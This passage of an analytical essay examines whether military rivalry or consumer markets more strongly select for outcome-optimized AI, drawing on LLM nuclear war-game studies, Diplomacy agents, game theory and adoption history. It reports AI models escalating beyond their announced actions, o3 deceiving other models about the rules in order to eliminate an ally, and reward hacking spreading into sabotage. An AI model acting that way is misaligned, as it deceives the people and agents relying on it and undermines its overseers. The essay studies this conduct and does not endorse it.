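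In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The options ran from complete surrender (−95) through a return to the starting positions (0), all-out conventional war (100), a limited nuclear strike (450) and a threat against major cities (850) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers.

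The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated lesser actions by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for yielding to its opponent.

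| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced moderate actions and then took them. It repeatedly underestimated how far its opponents would escalate, and they learned that they could escalate safely. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, which built trust, but went beyond them 70 percent of the time at middle levels. GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games despite having 57 percent of the nuclear power.

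GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of the games without one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, it had held back for so long that Gemini expected only a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them into strategic war.

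Chance alone probably does not explain the change. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, which may explain part of the change.

Escalation often won games, but it rarely made the other side back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals and threats, opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time. For actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28) in an appendix. Press accounts confuse these figures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies the 25 percent to cases in which an enemy had used nuclear weapons. The 95 percent figure causes similar confusion because it is also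 the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for both measures.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they completed all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, although one side slowly lost ground. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by turn five, and their game ended on turn seven. Anyone living in the two countries would prefer the first game, but GPT-5.2's win rate doesn't reflect this.

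### How the rules of the game shaped the result

Payne's rules penalized restraint. The more aggressive side took territory from the other, so two moderate players could not both come out ahead. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, whereas in a real crisis a country that destroyed its rival's cities would expect to lose its own.

Some of the instructions also pushed the models toward escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options because defeat would destroy their nation. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games and could only make actions more aggressive. The published rates of nuclear war include the results of accidents as well as deliberate choices.

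Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models show how language models behave, but very little about how people would act in a crisis. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict wars. The objection matters less for the premise about restraint, which is about how AI systems score. An army that trained a planner in a war game with rules like Payne's would reward it for escalating, whether or not the game resembled a war.

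Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 expert-written scenarios with fixed options. In scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer each time in only 43 percent of cases.

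In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulation runs based on more detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, stalemates were common and decisive victories were rare.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the language of the prompt, even when its side was certain to win without launching. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but when only a launch could prevent defeat, it launched in 90 percent of runs in English.

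GPT-5.2 therefore looked passive in half of Payne's study, cautious in the benchmark and ruthless in Touchent's game. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no score to maximize, whereas Touchent told them in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win and that there would be no retaliation. Restraint in these models seems to depend heavily on what the user asks for, and a military user can ask them to win.

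### Imitation did not guarantee restraint

All these models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and many still escalated, so staying close to human text is not enough to make a system restrained.

An earlier experiment supports this more directly. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis. Escalation was less common than peaceful action, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, but most of the models occasionally turned to extreme violence. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a base version of GPT-4 escalated most. It was the only model that developers had not trained further on human feedback, which makes it the closest of the five to a pure imitation of human text.

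Panda and Reddie offer a plausible reason. The classic works on nuclear strategy focus much more on threats and resolve than on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the published record that a model learns from.

Human text also contains restraint, and some prompts can elicit it from a model. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, its launch rate in the already-won game fell from 93 to 37 percent. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. In the English runs that didn't specify a reasoning language, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words and 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent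 suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons includes more of the victims' experience, but nobody outside the labs can check that against the training data.

Reward training can also add restraint. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in the open-ended games, became moderate because human raters had rewarded harmless answers, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. So a system's restraint also depends on which text it imitates and which outcomes its developers reward, not only on whether they choose imitation or outcome optimization.

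Restraint can be very easy to add. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small open model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting took fewer than 50 extra words in the prompt and cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. But Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so the results don't show how much restraint hindered those countries, if at all. A user could also easily remove the added instruction.

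### Limits and reciprocity

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only if it comes with a promise to hold back when the other side complies. Someone told "Stop or I'll shoot" has no reason to stop if they expect to be shot either way. A country that wants to coerce a rival therefore has to be able to hold back, and the rival has to believe that it will. A planner that attacks whenever an attack raises its score would struggle to make that promise believable.

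Schelling argued that enemies can also agree on limits without talking if the limits are simple enough for both to recognize. In the Korean War, the United States did not use nuclear weapons and largely kept its bombers south of the Yalu River, the border with China. A rule against any use of poison gas is easier to keep than a rule against using too much, because both sides can tell when somebody breaks it. This kind of restraint benefits a state only if the other side notices it and responds.

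Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, tested when such responses work. Around 1980 he invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments of a repeated game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Yet tit for tat, a very short program that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both tournaments.

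The result depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Let w be the probability of another round after each one. A player who always cooperates with tit for tat expects

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating does at least as well if w is at least 1/2. A cleverer player could alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 and 0 in turn, for a total of 5/(1 − w²). Cooperating does at least as well as that if w is at least 2/3. If both players know which round is the last, w is zero in that round, and neither gains anything by cooperating.

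GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's study fits this logic, since it held back while there was always another turn and attacked when there wasn't. It lost open-ended games because it mostly stayed moderate even when its opponents escalated. Tit for tat punishes every defection on the next move, so these losses do not show that reciprocity fails.

A more recent version of Axelrod's tournament supports the same conclusion. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which Payne calls catastrophic in hostile environments. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, and Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly.

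When two programs both play tit for tat, one accidental defection can make them keep retaliating against each other, so a program that sometimes cooperates after a defection does better. To get this benefit, an army needs a system that can hold back, retaliate and then stop.

Axelrod also described a real case, using research by the sociologist Tony Ashworth. In quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German soldiers who faced the same enemy for months often avoided killing each other. For example, they shelled at predictable times so that everyone could take cover. Soldiers on both sides gained from this, but their commanders wanted attrition and could not easily tell real attacks from staged ones. The commanders eventually ordered raids on enemy trenches, which were hard to fake because a successful raid brought back prisoners and a failed one left casualties.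 The raids destroyed the trust that the truces depended on, so a better measure of results made restraint much harder to sustain.

### Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play

The board game Diplomacy allows a more exact test of how useful imitation is in a conflict. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and write their orders at the same time. Attacks usually need support from another player's units, but any player can break a promise.

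In 2021, researchers at Facebook AI trained an agent to play the board game Diplomacy only by having it play against itself. It became superhuman in a two-player version. But in the full seven-player game, it did badly among agents that had learned from human games, because it had learned ways of playing that were incompatible with theirs.

The next year, the same group, by then part of Meta, kept the agent close to human play while it learned to win. They first trained a model to predict the moves of human players. The agent then chose its moves to maximize

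expected score − λ × (distance from the human model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy multiplies the human probability of each move by e^(Q/λ), where Q is the expected score of the move, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A large λ gives nearly pure imitation, and a λ close to zero gives nearly pure outcome optimization.

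Suppose people in some position keep a promise 90 percent of the time, and breaking it is worth one extra point. The agent breaks the promise about 23 percent of the time with λ = 1 and about 86 percent of the time with λ = 0.25.

The researchers entered two such agents alongside 62 people in a 200-game tournament with no negotiation. Both agents scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. The group's next agent, Cicero, could also negotiate in English. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

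These results are good evidence that staying close to human behavior doesn't always lower the score. It raised the score here because the other players were human and the agent needed their cooperation. But human Diplomacy players regularly betray each other, and an agent that imitates them learns to do that too. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) found that Cicero won mostly through better strategy and was worse than people at persuasion and deception.

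Restraint did worse in later games between language models. In June 2025 the media company Every had models play Diplomacy with negotiation. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it was good at deceiving the others. In one game it drew Claude Opus 4 away from an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then eliminated Opus. To avoid this, Opus needed to hold back less often, or at least check the rules.

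### Whether armies can use systems they don't trust

Outcome optimization may also be a military disadvantage. CNAS argues that AI's limited abilities used to be the main obstacle to its military use, but that a lack of trust will increasingly replace them. Greater capability improves an unreliable system but may worsen a misaligned one, which pursues something other than what its operators intended. For example, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will find more of them as it becomes more skilled.

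In CNAS's view, training on rewards makes this problem more likely because it can teach reward hacking, and models that learn to cheat on one task can also become more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. In war, the system also faces unfamiliar situations and enemies who try to confuse it, so faults that testers missed are more likely to appear.

An army that distrusts its best-scoring planner can still use it with restrictions, such as keeping it off the command network and having officers check every route, but these would take away much of the speed that made it attractive. A lower-scoring planner that the army trusted enough to connect directly to its trucks might then deliver more supplies. Amodei's objection that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons was partly an argument of this kind.

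CNAS mostly argues for obedience and reliability, not restraint. It defines alignment as pursuing the intended objectives, and a system that faithfully carries out a brutal plan meets that definition. The paper says national security work needs AI systems that can keep secrets, deceive and break rules when authorized, but don't do so otherwise. If developers learn to build such systems, outcome optimization will have fewer drawbacks for militaries but will still harm everyone else.

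Armies also may not wait for trustworthy systems, and human approval may not protect them if they don't. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that misaligned advisory software can lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation even where a person formally remains in control.

### When restraint pays

Parties benefit most reliably from restraint when they expect to keep dealing with each other and each can see what the other does. Two navies that patrol the same strait for decades meet these conditions, but a drone and the tank it is about to hit do not. Neither do two governments that both believe the present crisis will be their last.

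Observers can reward restraint even when the enemy does not. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro, 2010) compared Afghan districts with similar histories of violence. After a typical incident in which international forces killed or injured civilians, an average-sized district had about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks. An army could measure that increase and include it in a planner's score. But the paper found no similar reaction in Iraq, so a planner trained on one war could misjudge how people will react to civilian casualties in another.

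If a state depends on its allies, a planner whose conduct leads them to withhold help may also lose more than it wins on the battlefield. Britain reportedly withheld help over the American boat strikes.

The risk of mutual ruin is the strongest reason for restraint, but also the hardest to capture in a score. Suppose an aggressive planner has a 99 percent chance of winning each crisis and a 1 percent chance of getting both countries destroyed. Over 50 crises, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. No sane government would accept that risk to gain territory. But if the government tested the planner in 20 realistic simulated crises, it would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no disaster. In that case the planner would have a perfect record, and a more restrained competitor that had given ground in a few crises would look worse.

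## How strongly states and consumer markets each select

The fourth premise is that rivalry turns differences in results into adoption. States lose wars too rarely for defeat to cause much of this adoption, so the premise depends mostly on what armies choose to buy. An army that buys the aggressive planner because of its perfect record in simulated crises selects for outcome optimization without fighting a war.

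The strength of selection depends on how often competitors face a test, how much they lose if they fail, how clearly they can trace the result to the AI, and how closely others copy the winner. Consumer products face constant tests with small stakes and fairly clear results. Wars are rare and the stakes are enormous, but many factors besides AI affect the outcome.

### How markets select among firms

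*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) describes competition between firms as a kind of natural selection. Whether a firm survives depends on whether it makes a profit, whatever its managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they had planned well.

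A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. A chatbot company can therefore survive with a model that earns a profit against the others on sale, even if someone could build a more outcome-optimized one. If every company holds back from building such a model, none of them has to fail because of it.

Most firms try to adapt before the market eliminates them. Alchian expected them to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and AI companies copy quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with similar abilities and published the reinforcement learning method behind it.

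Copying helps only if firms can tell what caused the success. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, so a long winning record can be pure luck. Trial and error also requires people to judge whether each trial succeeded and to compare it with the alternatives, which is difficult when conditions keep changing.

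An army can't fight the same war again with different planners to compare the results. A consumer AI company can avoid much of this difficulty by giving two versions of its model to randomly chosen groups of users in the same week. If one group returns more often, the difference between the models is almost certainly the reason.

### How often states and firms die

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad cite the political scientist Kenneth Waltz for the view that states face "evolutionary pressure" to become more productive and better armed. But Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that few states die while many firms do, and that he would bet on France, and perhaps even Uganda, to outlast Ford or IBM.

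Businesses close far more often than states disappear. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. With roughly 65 states, that is a death rate of about 0.5 percent a year. In the United States, 306,000 private business establishments closed for good in the last quarter of 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). That was roughly 3 percent of all establishments. At that pace, about 12 percent would close in a year, more than 20 times the death rate of states in their deadliest period. The comparison is rough, because an establishment is a single workplace and the count includes shops closed by chains that survived.

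The gap has widened since 1945 because violent state deaths have almost stopped. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 also came back, as Poland did, while bankrupt companies rarely do.

States with the weakest armies were not reliably the ones that died. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states caught between two rivals were much more likely to die, and that the link between power and survival was tenuous. Better convoy planning could not have changed eighteenth-century Poland's position between Austria, Prussia and Russia. Lemke, in *How States Die*, used a broader definition of a state and also found that strength was unrelated to survival. Lemke found that states that won conflicts did not live longer either, although according to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, losing conflicts did raise the risk of death.

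Elimination is also weaker in consumer AI than the figures for all businesses suggest. In the bureau's manufacturing data, Poleg finds that young establishments close about 3.9 times as often as those at least ten years old, and that the smallest establishments account for 77 percent of closures. A few large companies provide most consumer AI, and they are more likely to change their models than to close. Selection in both settings therefore works mainly through copying and purchasing.

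### An invented example of selection speed

Animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change with the breeder's equation:

change per round = share carried over × selection differential

Suppose a herd of cows averages 20 liters of milk a day, and the farmer breeds only from cows that average 26. The selection differential is 6 liters. If half of that difference is heritable and the rest comes from better feed or luck, the daughters will average 23 liters.

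For AI, the trait would be how far a system is optimized for outcomes, scored on an arbitrary scale. The selection differential is how much higher the winning systems score than the average competitor. It will be large only if losers have to give up their systems and the AI strongly affected who lost. The share carried over depends on how faithfully others copy the winners. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are invented.

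| Setting | Rounds per year | Share carried over | Selection differential | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer market | 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| War every 20 years | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| Two exercises or observed foreign wars a year | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One war moves an army by 0.25, about six times as far as the market moves in a quarter. But wars are 80 quarters apart, and the market moves by 3.2 in that time. If states learned only from their own wars, the claim that rivalry favors outcome-optimized AI more strongly than consumer markets do would be badly wrong.

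States select slightly more strongly than consumer markets once they also learn from exercises and other countries' wars, but this lead disappears if the share carried over falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The differential can also be negative. For example, if an AI system fired on its own side during an exercise, the officers watching might order something more cautious. The claim that states select more strongly therefore depends on anticipatory adoption and on what leaders conclude from tests they did not lose.

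### Learning from other people's wars

Milner and Solstad provide the best historical evidence for anticipatory adoption. They tracked 20 technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was among states each year, using population, military strength, steel production and energy use. They expected that when power was more evenly spread, leaders would feel less secure and do more to speed up adoption.

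When concentration was one standard deviation below its mean, the use of new technologies grew about 31 percent faster, at 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. The effect of concentration was about 20 percent larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and ATMs, which do little to help a country resist invasion. Whether a country had been at war the year before made no clear difference. These results would fit the idea that fear of rivals matters more than fighting them.

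Sweden's first railroads show how a war can lead a state to invest in a technology. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state funding, and some opponents argued that railroads would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and although Sweden did not fight in it, parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, told the assembly that railroads were comparable to fortifications. People had known for years that railroads could move troops, but the war made defense seem urgent. In the early 1870s the government spent almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railroads.

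This evidence supports the fourth premise better than it supports the comparison with markets. Milner and Solstad note that industries with less concentrated revenues also adopt technology faster, so competition seems to affect firms in a similar way. They expect weaker pressure when a few countries hold most of the power, so their theory is a poor fit for a contest between two dominant powers like the United States and China. Also, a country can adopt a technology such as railroads without giving up any restraint, so faster adoption doesn't necessarily show that restraint was lost.

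The theory of military–economic adaptationism holds that economic and military competition both limit what societies can do with technology, because a society that refuses a useful technology will lose wealth or wars to one that accepts it. This gives a reason to expect pressure from both sources, but not to expect military competition to exert more.

Anticipatory adoption also depends on leaders judging correctly what wins. Hegseth's project to bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programs under one command is named after the Battle of Agincourt, where, he explained, an outnumbered English army won in 1415 with a new technology, the longbow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that France won the war about 38 years later, which Hegseth did not mention. Cannon contributed heavily to the French victories in the final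 campaigns, so a king who chose his weapons by studying Agincourt would have copied the side that eventually lost.

Armies can also take their beliefs from business. The Carnegie Endowment describes how militaries adopted digital models of the battlefield to eliminate waste and speed up operations, imitating companies under fierce market competition. Those companies could at least tell from their profits and losses whether the methods worked.

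### A choice between two rivals

Game theory gives another way to compare states with firms, based on what each side stands to gain or lose. Suppose two rivals have equal chances of prevailing in a contest worth V, and each must decide whether to drop a restraint, such as keeping convoys off the hospital street. Dropping it raises a side's chance of prevailing by d if the other side keeps its restraint, and restores equal chances if the other side has already dropped it. Either way, the side that drops it bears an expected loss of c from things like accidents, lawsuits and lost allies.

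A side that drops restraint gains dV and loses c, so each side does it if dV is greater than c, whatever the other side does. If both do it, their chances are equal again and each has lost c without gaining anything.

In an invented example, states have V = 100, d = 0.1 and c = 4, and firms have V = 10, d = 0.1 and c = 3.

| What the two sides do | Expected payoff to a state | Expected payoff to a firm |
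|---|---|---|
| Both keep restraint | 50 | 5 |
| Only the other side drops it | 40 | 4 |
| Only this side drops it | 56 | 3 |
| Both drop it | 46 | 2 |

A state does better by dropping restraint whether its rival keeps restraint (56 instead of 50) or drops it (46 instead of 40). Both states therefore drop it and get 46 each, although each would have had 50 if both had kept it. A firm that drops restraint gains 1 but loses 3, so both firms keep it.

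A side drops restraint when doing so raises its chances by an amount d greater than c/V, the ratio of its cost to its stake. This ratio is 0.04 for the states and 0.3 for the firms. These values rest on the assumptions that states have more at stake and lose less from the harm they do, so the game shows how the claim could be true but is not evidence that it is. A startup that could win a fortune and has no assets worth suing for would have a ratio closer to the states'. A firm would also drop restraint if doing so raised its chances by 0.4, which could happen if customers strongly preferred a flattering chatbot.

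The private cost leaves out harm to the patients in the hospital. If the convoys did another 8 units of harm to other people, the total cost would be 12, and a state that counted all of it would keep its trucks off the street even if the enemy didn't.

Leaders also have to guess d. Suppose dropping restraint raises a state's chances by only 0.02, but its generals believe it raises them by 0.1. The state will drop restraint, gain 2 and lose 4, and end up with 48 instead of 50 even if the rival never responds. If enough generals make this mistake, states could race toward systems that don't help any of them.

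Repeated contests give both states a reason to hold back, as in Axelrod's tournaments. If each state will drop restraint permanently once the other does, neither gains by dropping it first as long as the chance of another round is at least 0.6. Below that, the immediate gain of 6 outweighs the expected later losses of 4 a round. Restraint lasts only if each state can tell what the other has done, and the rules inside a planner are much harder to observe than a tank.

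### Racing when an accident would hurt everyone

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a different model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

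Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman add a number for enmity. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level works out as

safety = lead over the second team / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing anything below 0.3, and it would accept even a small chance of a safe victory over none. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2, the point at which the second team has nothing left to cut. That leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

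The model gives mixed support to the claim about states. Enmity increases the danger, and it is probably higher between hostile governments than between companies, whose staff can join the winner and whose shareholders can buy its stock. But the danger also tends to increase when there are more teams and when they know more about each other's capabilities, and commercial developers outnumber rival great powers and publish their test scores.

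Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less inclined to see secrecy as a safeguard. They point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and go to war. They consider war one of three dangers of a race between the United States and China, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. The two arguments are compatible, because ignorance of a rival's progress could make developers more careful while making a crisis more dangerous.

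Rendall and colleagues also find that belief in a race is stronger in Washington than the evidence about China warrants. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Anticipatory adoption can start even if only one government believes it is in a race, and the other may then respond by joining.

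### Slow purchasing, poor copies and fear of accidents

Armies can learn from exercises and foreign wars, so the rarity of war weakens selection between states less than it might seem. They also see combat more often than a list of wars would suggest. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Global Conflict Trends* notes that states can now strike from a distance with so few deaths that the attacks fall below its 500-death threshold for inclusion.

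Slow procurement is a more serious objection. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and by the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. If the army in the invented example could act on only one lesson every two years instead of two a year, its yearly change would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, less than a third of the market's.

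This delay affects software less. An army can update a convoy planner overnight, and even drones can reach Ukrainian units within days through ePoints. But if an army buys public models soon after their release, as the Pentagon plans to, its rounds of selection follow the market's, so the models it uses cannot become very different from the market's.

Armies also copy one another slowly. Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iranian-designed Shahed drones in September 2022, and the United States deployed its own drone based on the Shahed about three years later, in late 2025. DeepSeek, by contrast, took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. An army can also own a weapon without using it well. The Dupuy Institute, drawing on the work of military historian Trevor Dupuy, attributes successful adoption to conditions that include capable military leadership and coordination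 between the armed forces and the national economy. It also expects armies to keep finding ways to offset more lethal weapons, so new technology may lead to indecisive battles with heavy losses. In that case, it would be hard to identify a winner to copy.

An army's use of AI may be especially hard to copy. *Engines of Power* argues that the deepest military changes probably come more from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer than from single inventions like the aircraft carrier. It is harder for a rival to see how an army has reorganized its staff around thousands of small uses of software than to photograph a carrier. The trained model itself, however, is a file, so anyone who steals it can copy it perfectly, unlike the skill a longbowman gained over years of training.

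Leaders may also hold back because they fear accidents. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, discuss two possible effects of war. A long war creates pressure to deploy AI before it is safe, especially if safety reduces speed or capability. But a failure in the middle of a war can be disastrous, so commanders may prefer a slower system that they know to be reliable. Kempkey and colleagues don't know which effect is larger, or whether such wars add much to the pressure that AI competition will create anyway. In the two-player game, fear of accidents raises c. If a state's generals estimate the expected loss from an unrestrained planner at 12 instead of 4, the state will not use the planner for a gain of 10.

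Fear of accidents restrains an army only when the army itself expects to suffer from them. A general will fear an AI planner that might send the army's trucks into its own minefield, but may not fear one that endangers a foreign hospital.

### Algorithmic trading and social media feeds

Financial markets are evidence against the view that states select most strongly. A trading program buys and sells within fractions of a second, and at the end of each day the firm knows to the dollar how much the program made. Profit is the firm's actual goal, so it hardly needs a proxy for success. The firm can give more money to the programs that earn the most and shut down the others the same evening.

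The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured how long traders could profit from small differences between the prices of a stock index future in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. In 2010 one company opened a cable between the two cities that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Nobody can approve trades by hand at that speed, so a firm that required a person to approve each one would have lost this business.

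If trading has 50 rounds a year and otherwise the same invented numbers as the consumer market (0.8 and 0.05), the breeder's equation gives a change of 2 a year, ten times the change for the army that learns from exercises.

Losing can also be as sudden as a military defeat. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A competitor bought the firm the next year. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, automated selling helped erase roughly a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes, though most of it returned the same day. After the crash, regulators required brokers to put risk controls on their systems, and exchanges began to pause trading in stocks whose prices moved too fast. These limits apply to all competitors, so no firm loses business to a rival by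 obeying them.

This suggests that frequent, clear scores can lead organizations to remove people from decisions faster than hostility between states can. It does not refute the claim, because trading firms compete with one another and don't sell AI to the public. Similar pressure should exist in military work where results come as quickly and clearly as trading profits, such as missile defense or attacks on computer networks.

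Social media feeds are closer to a consumer market, although users don't pay for them. Companies have long ranked posts with models that predict what people will click, watch or share, and they test changes on random groups of users. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor posts that drew comments and reactions from friends. According to internal documents disclosed by a former employee in 2021, the company's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage. Billions of people were using such outcome-optimized systems well before armies had much AI. Anyone who claims that rivalry between states selects for these systems more strongly needs to explain why they spread first in consumer technology, and one answer is that attention is far easier to measure than security.

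### What Ukraine, the United States and China have adopted

Ukraine and Russia face the strongest pressure, and both have adopted AI quickly. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Ukraine's Avengers system scanned drone video and flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. Russia's Lancet attack drones carried a commercial Nvidia computer that recognized targets during the final approach. The war had shortened development cycles from years to months, but neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms.

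Much of this autonomy solves a technical problem. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, so manufacturers added software that can follow a target after the pilot has chosen it. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated that such software raised the share of attacks that hit from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. That gain explains why units want the software, but the pilot still picks the target, so an army can adopt it without giving up any restraint. Armies' restraint would face a harder test if software that chose its own targets offered a gain that large.

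Lessons from the war in Ukraine have spread beyond the Russian and Ukrainian armies. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which Russia, China, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield experience and components. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran has used lessons from Ukraine to improve weapons that it later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah. For China, Iran and North Korea, Ukraine is the observed foreign war in the third row of the breeder's table.

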